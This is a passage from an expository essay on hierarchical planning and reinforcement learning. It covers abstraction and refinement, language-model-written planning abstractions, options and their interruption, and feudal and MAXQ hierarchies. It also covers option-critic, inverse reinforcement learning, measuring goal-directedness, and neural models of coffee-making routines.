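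A high-level theory might describe the actions "get A onto B" and "get B onto C" as leaving each other's results intact. Such a theory isn't sound in the previous framework's sense, because it describes the actions' effects wrongly. One remedy is to choose better subgoals. If the planner builds the tower from the bottom, with C on the table as its first subgoal, it can achieve all three subgoals in order without undoing anything. A human author can also put knowledge of the right order into the methods. Shrobe, a computer scientist at MIT, describes a relative of task networks in which a method can include a test that forbids its use while certain goals are unsatisfied. Here, the test could forbid putting a block on its target until the target and everything below it are in place.

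### Leaving the choice of refinement open

Another remedy is to avoid committing to a refinement too early. Marthi and colleagues introduced angelic semantics, in which an abstract action stands for the set of all detailed plans that would carry it out. The semantics is called "angelic" because the agent itself will choose from the set, so it can pick the plan that suits it best. In the blocks puzzle, the set for "get A onto B" includes the three-move solution, which also puts B on C along the way.

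These sets are usually far too large to list. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, instead calculate a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the best detailed plan in each set. The bounds answer several questions before anyone has found a detailed plan:

- If the lower bound is infinite, the abstract plan has no refinement, and the planner discards it.
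- If the upper bound is finite, a refinement exists.
- If the lower bound of one plan is above the upper bound of another, the planner discards the first.
- If the bounds settle nothing, the planner divides the set into smaller ones, whose bounds may be tighter.

Suppose an ordinary parcel could go by route B in 4 to 9 minutes or by route C in 10 to 14. The planner can reject route C without looking at its individual roads. If route C took 7 to 14 minutes, the planner would have to look more closely.

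Vega-Brown and Roy prove that this procedure never discards the best plan if the bounds are correct and dividing a set doesn't lose any of the detailed plans in it. They tested it on a robot that has to press switches in the right order to open doors, and found near-optimal plans in problems with 10¹³ states. This seems a good answer to the downward refinement problem, since the planner no longer needs every abstract plan to have a refinement. But someone has to supply the bounds, and correct bounds can still be too wide to be useful, as bounds of zero and infinity would be.

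The method also assumes that the agent makes all the choices. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) gives an example in which a driver may get a flat tyre on any road, and only some places have a spare. The direct route takes two roads, but it fails if the driver gets a flat on the first, because the stop between them has no spare. A longer route of four roads has a spare at every stop. A high-level strategy that works whatever the environment does can be refined into a detailed strategy that also does, provided that the agent can always complete the detailed steps of each high-level action, even when it can't control the outcome.

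### Abstractions written by language models

All of these methods require experts to spend a lot of time choosing the high-level actions and facts. Researchers have recently tried using language models instead. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o detailed planning problems, each with a purpose, such as leaving out the steps of logging in. Human experts then scored how many of the necessary changes the model had made correctly. It attempted each problem five times, and the table gives the range of average scores across problems.

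| Kind of abstraction | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a detail | Ignore the view from a hotel room | 97–100% |
| Merging alternatives | Booking a hotel or an Airbnb becomes "book accommodation" | 87–100% |
| Merging a sequence | Entering a username and a password becomes "log in" | 48–100% |
| Merging alternative sequences | Preparing and teaching a workshop, on campus or online, becomes one action | 44–70% |

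The model was better at merging actions than at defining the facts that go with them, such as a single fact meaning "unloaded and signed for". It also sometimes chose the wrong level of abstraction: when asked to summarise a robot's food deliveries, it could merge everything into "pick up and deliver" where the experts wanted two separate actions. The researchers did not formally check the results for soundness, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the abstract plans have refinements.

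*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Cui, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested refinements directly. The researchers asked newer models for one abstraction that would work for many problems of the same type. For a robot that carries balls between rooms, GPT-5.2 produced an abstraction that works for any number of balls. It consists of a count of the balls still to move and three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding a ball. A separate program then solved the abstract problem, tried to refine the solution on a few training problems, and reported any failure to the model, which had up to ten chances to correct its abstraction. The table shows the share of new problems that GPT-5.2's abstractions solved.

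| Type of problem | Without error reports | With error reports |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering newspapers | 70% | 100% |
| Stacking items by weight | 75% | 100% |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 0% | 85% |
| Taking passengers up and down in lifts | 0% | 40% |
| Ferrying cars between islands | 15% | 100% |
| Collecting spanners along a one-way corridor | 0% | 0% |
| Hiking across hills to a destination | 0% | 0% |

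Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5.2 on two types of problem when it received error reports, and DeepSeek and Qwen did worse. The format partly caused the two complete failures. For the corridor, GPT-5.2 suggested the sensible high-level action "walk to a spanner", but the format allowed only one low-level action per high-level action, and walking there takes several. The hiking problem depends on distance, which the format couldn't express. The large gains from error reports suggest that models can repair many of their abstractions once something checks them. But passing the check on a few training problems doesn't prove that an abstraction is sound for the rest.

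A program can also build up its abstractions gradually. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, a system that uses GPT-4o to write high-level actions such as "pick up" and "unlock" while it plays easy levels of a game. It then reuses these actions in harder levels, where one planner orders them and another finds the individual moves for each. On a level that combined both skills, it used about 2,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), compared with about 45,000 when the same system had to start afresh. Every system tested failed the second of three such levels, and only TheoryCoder-2 solved both the first and the third.

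TheoryCoder-2 also writes small programs that check whether a high-level fact, such as "the door is open", is true in the detailed state of the game, and these programs were its weak point. When the game listed open doors and closed doors as two different kinds of object, the system wrote programs that wrongly relied on an open door disappearing from the list. It wrote correct programs when each door was a single object marked as closed or not. A planner using the faulty programs could open a door and still fail to detect that it had achieved its subgoal.

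## Options as units of behaviour, and the cost of committing to them

A planner that can't detect an open door also can't tell when to stop trying to open it. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which behaviour brings reward, the rule for stopping is part of the standard definition of a high-level action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such an action an option and gave it three parts:

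- The *start set*, I, contains the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- The *policy*, π, gives the probability of each primitive action while the option is running.
- The *termination rule*, β, gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

The start set of the option "open the door" is every state with a door present. Following the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination rule ends the option when the door is open. A primitive action also counts as an option that always ends after one step. The agent picks an option, follows its policy until the termination rule ends it, and then picks another.

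### What an option is worth

Options take different numbers of steps, and mathematicians call a decision process with this feature semi-Markov. The agent can compare options by means of a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s, o, s′) V(s′) ], where the sum runs over every s′.

- V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s if it chooses only among its options.
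- r(s, o) is the reward it expects while option o is running, with later rewards counting for less.
- p(s, o, s′) combines the chance that o ends in s′ with the delay. An ending after k steps contributes its probability times γᵏ.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the delivery robot is considering the option "drive to junction 2". With probability 0.8 it gets there in three steps, and with probability 0.2 it ends up at junction 1 after two. The expected discounted reward along the way is 0.8 × (−2.71) + 0.2 × (−1.9), or about −2.55. If junction 2 is worth 10 and junction 1 is worth 5, the expected discounted value of the junction where the robot ends up is 0.8 × 0.729 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.81 × 5, or about 6.64. The option is therefore worth about 4.09, and the robot should take it unless another option is worth more.

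Sutton and colleagues tested this kind of planning on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room had two options, one for walking to each of its exits. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner using these options had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. After the same two rounds, a planner using single moves had worked out values only for the cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as the options, because the options all ended in hallways.

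If the predictions for each option are correct, the agent is guaranteed to achieve the value it planned for. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning over merged states, which has no such guarantee. Options summarise behaviour over time but leave the states as detailed as before, so the same option can have different predictions for the robot on the main road and the robot on the side road. The guarantee doesn't rely on encapsulation, but it covers only the best plan that uses the given options, and a better plan may exist outside them.

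### "It is doing X until Y"

An option supports explanations of the form "it is doing X until Y", where the policy supplies X and the termination rule supplies Y. Knowing that a robot is driving to its charger until it docks lets us predict what it will do in places it hasn't reached yet and when it will next make a choice. Such an explanation can include information that the current state doesn't. For example, the options for picking up an object and putting it down may call for different movements from the same arm position, so predicting the next movement requires knowing the option as well as the position.

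But Y doesn't have to be a goal. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, the docking option ends when the robot has docked and also when the charger is out of sight. The first ending is a success and the second a failure, but the option's three parts don't distinguish between them. An option may also end after a fixed time, as the textbook robot's trip does after 200 steps. To call docking the robot's subgoal, we have to add that the robot values being docked more than losing sight of the charger.

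The definition also allows options that nobody would want to explain, such as "turn left in every second cell until a coin lands heads", which has the required start set, policy and termination rule. An option does not include the reason the agent chose it, which depends on the values of the other options. "It is driving to the charger until it docks" answers "What is it doing?" well, but it answers Anscombe's "Why?" only if we also know those values.

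### Feudal reinforcement learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy whose parts do have goals, because each part sets a task for the part below. They called the parts managers and sub-managers and trained them on a maze. The program divides the maze into quarters, then divides each quarter the same way, and so on, with one manager for each region. A manager can command a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal within the present one, but only the lowest level moves the agent.

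Two principles govern the training:

- *Reward hiding:* a sub-manager receives a reward for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps anyone higher up. If it reaches the final goal by disobeying, it gets nothing.
- *Information hiding:* a manager receives the agent's position only in as much detail as its own choices require. A sub-manager has no access to the task its manager is working on, and a manager has no access to the way its command gets carried out, apart from whether it succeeded and what it cost.

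The commands initially have no set meaning for the sub-managers. Each sub-manager learns which choices bring reward under each command, so the lower levels can become competent even when the commands they receive are mistaken.

This design gives every move a short explanation. The agent goes north because the command at that level was "north", and this is true even when going north is a bad idea. Unlike Anscombe's man at the pump, who could give all his reasons himself, the program has no single part that stores the full series of reasons, so an observer has to piece it together from the commands at each level.

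In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower at first than standard Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each move in each state, because it wasted many moves on commands that couldn't work. Later it learned much faster, because it could send the agent straight to a distant region. The same pattern appeared when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had done little to tune either method, so the size of the difference means little. The feudal system also learned to make large moves that the current goal didn't require, which could help with the next one.

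In one cell near a barrier, the trained system tended to go north because of where the region boundaries happened to fall, although south was better. Dayan and Hinton were more worried that what happens next may depend on details the coarse states leave out, which can make the higher-level problem insoluble. Roadworks caused the same failure of encapsulation in the delivery robot's district.

### A good subtask in a bad plan

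A hierarchy can also fail when every part does its own job perfectly. Thomas Dietterich analysed this problem for MAXQ, his method for learning a hierarchy of subtasks. MAXQ splits the value of choosing a subtask into two amounts, the reward the agent collects during the subtask and the reward the parent task can expect afterwards. Dietterich distinguished two standards for the resulting behaviour:

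- It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.
- It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward that the hierarchy allows.

Suppose the delivery robot is in a room with two doors and has to reach the café. Its top level can only command "leave the room", and a separate policy for that subtask chooses the door.

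| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from there to the café | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Far | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the subtask counts only the steps inside the room, its best policy uses the near door. The resulting behaviour is recursively optimal but takes 11 steps, while the hierarchically optimal behaviour uses the far door and takes 8. Someone who inspected only the subtask's policy would find nothing to improve, since it gets the robot out of the room as fast as possible. The subtask's objective wrongly gives both doors the same value as places to finish, even though the length of the rest of the trip depends on which door the robot used.

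One remedy is to give the top level two commands, one for each door. Another is to change the reward for finishing the subtask, which Liu and Jing (2026) call the exit reward in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The exit reward is usually zero in systems that train each subtask on its own goal. In systems that learn options, it is usually the value that the parent task assigns to the state where the option ended. With this second kind of exit reward, the near door scores −2 − 9 = −11 and the far door scores −4 − 4 = −8, so the robot takes the far door.

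Using the far door improves the trip to the café but makes the robot's behaviour harder to explain. When it used the near door, we could say that this was the quickest way out, without mentioning the café. Its use of the far door makes sense only to someone who knows where it is going next. The policy for leaving the room is also harder to reuse, because it now suits trips to the café and may be wrong for trips elsewhere.

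### Interrupting an option

Even a well-chosen option can become a poor one halfway through, and Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent can gain by stopping early. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o until it ends, and let V(s) now be the value of choosing afresh in state s by the agent's usual policy. Their rule is to interrupt o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). From any starting state, an agent that follows this rule does at least as well as one that always finishes its options, and it does strictly better if there is some chance of an interruption. The rule takes little extra computation because the agent has already calculated these values to choose its options.

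In the main example, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. If it must reach each landmark before turning, the best trip takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt one option to start another, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The best possible route, using single movements in any direction, takes 425. In another example, a weight has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to a halt at position 1, and another takes it on to position 2 from anywhere past 0.5. The trip takes more than 200 steps if the weight has to finish the first option and stop halfway, and 121 if that option can be interrupted.

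### When a task ends and when the agent may reconsider

Liu and Jing argue that a termination rule normally determines when a subtask ends, and therefore which rewards count towards it. It also determines when the agent may make a new choice. They separate these two functions, so that an agent can keep the same subtasks, with the same endings and rewards, and still choose a new subtask at every step.

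They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which each step costs 1. The agent can reach the goal by a left-hand route of 12 steps or a right-hand route of 14, and it always heads for a subgoal exactly five steps away. Each route passes through a corner cell that, half the time, carries the agent further along, two cells up the corridor on the left and all the way to the top on the right.

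Liu and Jing work out the best policy for choosing subgoals when an agent finishes each one, and the best policy when it reconsiders at every step. They then run each policy with and without reconsidering at every step.

| Choice of subgoals | Agent finishes each subgoal | Agent reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing | −12 | −11 |
| Best for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

- *−12:* The agent goes left, with its first subgoal just above the corner. If the corner carries it past the subgoal, it turns round and goes back. It takes 12 steps whether or not it is lucky.
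- *−11:* The agent chooses subgoals by the same policy but may change its mind. If the corner carries it past the first subgoal, it picks a new one further on, so it takes 10 steps half the time and 12 otherwise.
- *−8:* The agent goes right and keeps stepping out of the corner cell and back in until it gets carried to the top. On average this takes 1 step to reach the corner, 2 more of waiting and 5 to the goal.
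- *−14:* The agent goes right with its first subgoal halfway up the corridor. If the corner carries it to the top, it walks back down to the subgoal and then up again.

Letting the agent reconsider saves one step on average, and choosing subgoals with that in mind saves three more. The second change works only with the first, because a policy designed for an agent that reconsiders scores −14, the worst of the four, when the agent doesn't.

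Reconsidering at every step is not always best, but Liu and Jing prove that it is at least as good as any other schedule if two conditions hold. First, the policy must be the best one for the agent's original schedule, with all other policies fixed. Second, the hierarchy must be *compatible*, which means either that it has only two levels or that every choice available to a lower task is also available to the top task.

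Adding a level to the room with two doors shows why compatibility matters. The top level can command only "leave the room", that subtask chooses a door, and a third level walks to it. Suppose the robot starts close to one door and sets off towards it, but someone pushes it to a spot 4 steps from that door and 2 from the other. If it continues to the first door, it needs 4 steps to get there and 4 more beyond it, or 8 in total. If it reconsiders, the subtask switches to the other door, which is now the quicker way out, and the robot needs 2 steps to get there and 9 more beyond it, or 11 in total. The top level can't prevent the switch because it has no command for a particular door. Persistence helps here because the subtask and the whole task have different aims.

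### Reconsidering in trained agents

When an agent is being trained, constant reconsidering can also interfere with learning. A subtask that is repeatedly interrupted rarely finishes, and the record of what happened next includes actions from other subtasks. Liu and Jing found that agents that reconsidered from the start of training did worse. Their preferred method lets the agent finish its subtasks while it gathers experience, but calculates the top level's values as if the agent would reconsider at every step.

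They tested this in versions of the four rooms where moves sometimes go wrong. In the "slip" version, a third of moves go to a random neighbouring cell. In the "jump" version, a third land on a random cell anywhere, and the rest can slip. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal about halfway through training.

| Version | Number of options | Finishes options | Same agent, reconsiders | Trained for reconsidering |
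|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jump | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Results for the four-option agents varied a great deal between training runs, but the order is the same in every row and matches the theory. The benefit of reconsidering also depends on how much goes wrong. A simulated walking robot reached its target in 91.7% of attempts when it finished its subgoals and 94.0% when it reconsidered them. With random disturbances, reconsidering raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. On a simulated running task, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

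### Better behaviour and weaker explanations

An agent that constantly reconsiders which option to follow may act better, but its options explain less of its behaviour. For example, an agent that cuts corners between landmarks is always heading for some landmark, but it often turns away before arriving, so it is often false to say that it is heading for the third landmark until it gets there.

The agent that scores −8 is a more extreme case. When waiting in the right-hand corner, its subgoal is five cells up the corridor, so it steps up. Its subgoal then becomes a cell back along the bottom row, so it steps down. It can repeat this many times without reaching either subgoal. Each subgoal correctly predicts the next move but gives a wrong idea of the moves after that. The agent is actually waiting for the corner to carry it to the top, and none of its subgoals corresponds to that.

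The options still have some explanatory use. Sutton and colleagues note that even an agent that never follows an option for more than one step uses the options to calculate its values. "It turned because heading for the fourth landmark had become more valuable" can be a correct causal explanation, and changing that value from outside would change when the agent turns. But we can no longer use the option to explain how long the behaviour will last.

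Bratman argued that people should keep to plans because they can't work everything out again at each moment. An agent with a stored table of values can reconsider with very little computation, so his argument barely applies to it. A designer who wants predictable behaviour can still require persistence and accept worse performance. The agent could also compromise by switching only when the gain is large, since the interruption theorem doesn't require it to take every opportunity to interrupt. Then "it will go on until Y unless something much better comes up" would be true.

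### Options that a program learns for itself

The options so far came from people. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, introduced a method that learns the policies and termination rules from the task's ordinary rewards. The designer supplies only the number of options. To learn when an option should end, the method calculates its advantage in the current state,

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s),

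which is the value of continuing minus the value of choosing afresh. If continuing is worth 10 and a fresh choice is worth 8, the advantage is 2 and the method makes the option less likely to end there. If a fresh choice is worth 11, the option becomes more likely to end. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) points out that this has the same structure as interruption, except that the change happens gradually, during learning.

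Some of the learned options were easy to describe. In the four rooms, they tended to end near doorways, although the program had not been given the information that doorways were useful. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than agents without options. In the video game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one to move up and the other to move down.

But learned options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step. If the agent always picks the best available option, V(s) is the value of that option. No option can be worth more, so the advantage is never above zero. The method therefore never makes an option last longer, and any small disadvantage makes it shorter. Bacon and colleagues expected this, since primitive actions are in theory enough to solve any such problem. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) warns that options which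 serve only to maximise reward tend to disappear in the long run.

The opposite collapse is possible for the same reason. A single policy can be the best for the whole task, so one option could learn all of it and never switch to another. In either collapse, "it is doing X until Y" becomes "it is taking this step until the step is over" or "it is doing the task until the task is done", and neither description adds a level between the primitive actions and the overall goal.

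Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *A small bonus for continuing.* Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage. If the best option is worth 10 and the current one 9.995, the advantage rises from −0.005 to 0.005, and the option lasts longer.
- *A deliberation cost.* Harb and colleagues charge the agent for switching, so a new option has to be better than the current one by a set margin. They took the idea from Herbert Simon's work on decision-makers with limited resources.
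- *Different endings for acting and learning.* According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Harutyunyan and colleagues let the agent act with long options while it learns short ones from the same experience.
- *A different objective for endings.* *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) keeps most of option-critic but replaces the objective for the termination rule with one intended to make the options diverse.

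Bonuses and switching costs lengthen options, but they also weaken the conclusions we can draw from an option's length. An option may last exactly until a doorway because the doorway is a natural subgoal or because the designer chose that margin. Repeating the training with other margins would help to separate these explanations. A margin that is too large also makes the second kind of collapse more likely, because switching is then never worthwhile.

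Research on option-critic continues. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies it to neural networks that use only some of their parts, called experts, for any given input. (Looking for options in the activations of networks that weren't built with any is a different kind of research.)

### The search for good options

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many ways to find options automatically. Some methods use the agent's own experience, some use recorded data, and the newest use large language models and similar systems, for instance to judge the agent's progress or to write reward functions as code. The survey concludes that it is still unclear what makes a set of options good, or which problems need them.

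Options can help an agent explore, work out which of its decisions mattered, and reuse what it has learned. Options that fit the problem badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Finding options also takes computation and experience, and using them has to save at least as much to be worthwhile.

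The survey lists interpretability as a possible benefit, since "reach the stairs" is easier to follow than a list of forces on a robot's joints, but notes that not all of these methods produce behaviour people can interpret. That caution is sensible, because methods that choose options for their effect on reward or exploration don't select for ones that are simple to name.

Agents that invent their own subgoals may also pursue ones they can't reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that use a generative model to imagine states to aim for. Some of these states can never be reached, and others can't be reached from where the agent is. Most of the agents pursued these targets without checking whether they were feasible, and behaved erratically while doing so. Zhao trained a separate evaluator to reject targets it judged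 infeasible, which significantly improved several kinds of agent. Without the evaluator, the subgoal explains what such an agent is trying to do but not what it will achieve, as with Anscombe's man and the leaking pipe.

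## Whether behaviour alone reveals a hierarchy of goals

Zhao's agents store the states they aim for, so a researcher can look up a subgoal even if the agent never reaches it. Someone watching an unfamiliar person or machine can observe only behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits several hierarchies of goals.

### One walk, three goal trees

Suppose a woman does the following one afternoon:

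1. She leaves her office with a letter that has no stamp.
2. She walks to the square.
3. She buys a coffee with a banknote and gets coins in change.
4. She buys a stamp from a machine that takes only coins.
5. She posts the letter and walks back with the coffee.

At least three goal trees fit these actions:

- *Two errands.* She wants a coffee and she wants to post the letter, and neither serves the other.
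- *Coffee for the coins.* She wants to post the letter. She needs coins for the stamp, and buying a coffee is how she gets them.
- *A break.* She wants to get out of the office, and the coffee and the letter are pretexts.

Watching the walk more closely wouldn't help, because every step is the same in all three cases. A designer's mapping can guarantee that a robot's log has only one high-level interpretation, but nobody has supplied such a mapping for this walk. To tell the cases apart, an observer would have to see what she does when circumstances change.

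| Change | Two errands | Coffee for the coins | A break |
|---|---|---|---|
| She already has coins | Buys the coffee | Skips the coffee | Buys the coffee |
| A colleague brings her a coffee and takes the letter | Stays in | Stays in | Goes out anyway |

These two tests distinguish the three trees from each other, but not from every other possible tree. For example, she would pass both tests for "a break" even if she were going to the square to see a friend who works at the café.

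If she is running two errands, walking to the square serves both goals. That action then belongs under two goals in the diagram, so the diagram isn't strictly a tree. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties for agents that never stop learning. One is the ability to coordinate overlapping subplans, for instance by interleaving their actions.

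"Why is she walking to the square?" then has two correct answers, and how much each explains depends on what the errands are worth to her. Suppose each is worth 3. If the drawbacks of the walk amount to 2, she would have gone for either errand alone, so by List and Menzies's test neither errand made the difference, but having at least one errand in the square did. If the drawbacks amount to 5, neither errand would have been enough alone, so each made a difference. An observer would see the same walk in both cases.

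### Why behaviour does not determine rewards

An observer who knew what she would do in every situation might seem able to work out the rest. But even a complete policy doesn't determine the rewards behind it. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning, face several ambiguities:

- *No preferences.* Zero rewards fit any behaviour at all.
- *Scale.* Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged.
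- *Skill.* A long route through the park may be the best one for someone who likes parks, or a mistake by someone who doesn't know the short way.

Rewards that cancel out are a bigger problem for anyone looking for subgoals. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that we can pick any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

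without changing which policies are best. (In a task that ends, Φ has to be zero at the end.) Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 5 at the café and 0 everywhere else. The woman now gains 5 when she reaches the café and loses 5 when she leaves it, so every completed walk has the same total as before. Under R′, reaching the café looks like a subgoal with a reward of its own, while under R it may be just a place on the way. Closing roads or moving the post box wouldn't tell the two apart, because the theorem holds whatever the effects of her actions are.

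A reward partway through a task is therefore poor evidence of a subgoal. Her behaviour when her usual means fails is better evidence. If the café is shut and she looks for coins elsewhere, the coffee was probably a means to the stamp. Whether the coffee was a means is a fact about her policy, so her behaviour in enough different situations can reveal it even though her rewards remain unknown.

### A measure of goal-directedness

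*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test of predictive success into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with some degree of skill, than by guessing at random.

For an agent with utility function U and skill β, the predicted probability of choosing action d in state s is

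π_β(d | s) = exp(βQ(s, d)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, d′)), where the sum runs over every available action d′.

Here Q(s, d) is the utility the agent can expect after choosing d, if it goes on choosing with the same skill. When β is 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the agent takes the best action more and more reliably. Among all policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the skill. The measure for an agent whose actual policy is π is then

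MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does.

In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log 0.5, or about −0.69, for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese is equally good evidence that the mouse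 cares where it is.

An observer can use the measure without a known utility function by choosing some variables, such as the position of the cheese, and searching for the utility function over them that best predicts the agent's behaviour. Suppose the woman's actions affect whether her letter arrives tomorrow only through whether it is in the box by five o'clock. MacDermott and colleagues prove that she must then score at least as high for having the letter in the box by then as for having it arrive tomorrow. In such cases the measure can't show that one is a means to the other, because an agent that reliably pursues the means looks just like one that wants it for its own sake.

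The search may also settle on a goal that is too narrow. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal region of one to four squares while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew, the agent's score for its true reward fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of trying to reach the region. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour very well. Similarly, someone who always buys coffee at the nearest café may seem to want that café's coffee in particular.

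### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chose the model. They have several objections:

- *Detail.* A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. In general, it is hard to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.
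- *Goals out of reach.* If there is no cheese, or if the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, random movement is as good as any other. Every mouse then seems to be pursuing the goal perfectly.
- *Other agents.* If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. Models that include this quickly become too large to compute, and models that leave it out may predict badly.

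The objection about unreachable goals is the weakest. If every action has the same expected utility, the predicted policy is random for every β, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure gives 0 when there is no cheese, but point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score. That matters only if we read the score as a share of the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues read it as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a mouse that cannot affect the cheese provides no such evidence.

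Treating the second mouse's policy as part of the environment partly answers the objection about other agents. The first mouse's score is then well defined, though it may change if the second mouse adapts.

The objection about detail is much stronger, and the experiment with the goal squares supports it. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another kind or feed the mouse first, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like these might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. But the experimenter has to think of the alternative goals first. The choice of variables matters too, because any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs.

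I don't think this makes the measure subjective. Two observers who choose the same variables and the same environment will get the same score, just as two people who use the same reference point will agree on a train's speed. But we can't say how goal-directed an agent is until we specify towards what and in which situations. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is smaller than their title suggests.

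### Making coffee without goals

Psychologists have argued about whether people's routines come from a stored hierarchy. In 2000, Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a model of a person making coffee, with one unit for each action and further units, called schemas, for subtasks such as adding sugar. Goal units controlled when a schema could activate the units below it.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a neural network that had no such units. At each step, the network's input listed the features of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and its output was an action, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". A hidden layer also received its own previous state, so it could carry information forward. The network learned four ways to make coffee, with the sugar added before or after the cream and from a packet or a bowl, and two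 ways to make tea. It also learned from 267 single steps that showed which actions were plausible in which situations.

The network couldn't do this just by reacting to what was in front of it. At several points in one 37-step version of the task, it looked at a cup of brown liquid while holding a spoon, and the right action was sometimes to stir, sometimes to look for the sugar and sometimes to look for the cream. Any instruction to make coffee or tea appeared only at the first step.

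The network learned the tasks, and its behaviour had the usual hierarchical form, with actions grouped into subtasks and subtasks into the task of making a drink. But a single pattern of activity across the hidden layer represented the current step, the subtask and the drink together, and no unit stood for "add sugar". When Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the signals that the layer sent back to itself, the network made errors like people's everyday slips. More noise produced errors like those of patients whose brain damage makes everyday tasks hard to carry out.

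Botvinick and Plaut saw this flexibility as an advantage. They imagined a waiter with three regular customers: one takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. A model with a single unit for adding sugar can't easily vary the amount, while a model with three separate units doesn't capture how much the three routines have in common. A network can learn overlapping patterns for all three.

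*Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (Cooper and Shallice, 2006) compares the two models and defends the traditional view that goals and schemas help cause what people do. Goal units make it easy to explain why someone who finds the sugar bowl empty reaches for a packet, because using the bowl and using a packet are both ways of meeting the same goal. *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2006) replies that the critics mistook superficial details of the simulation for fundamental problems with the theory.

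Both models produce ordinary coffee-making, so to distinguish them, researchers looked at what happens when something disturbs the routine. In 2005, Botvinick and Bylsma repeatedly interrupted people who were making coffee. People made more slips in choosing the next subtask when they had been interrupted in the middle of a subtask than when they had been interrupted at its end. The network had predicted this surprising result. Adding sugar involves the same steps for tea and coffee, so halfway through, the network's hidden-layer patterns for the two drinks are very similar, and a small disturbance can turn one into the other.

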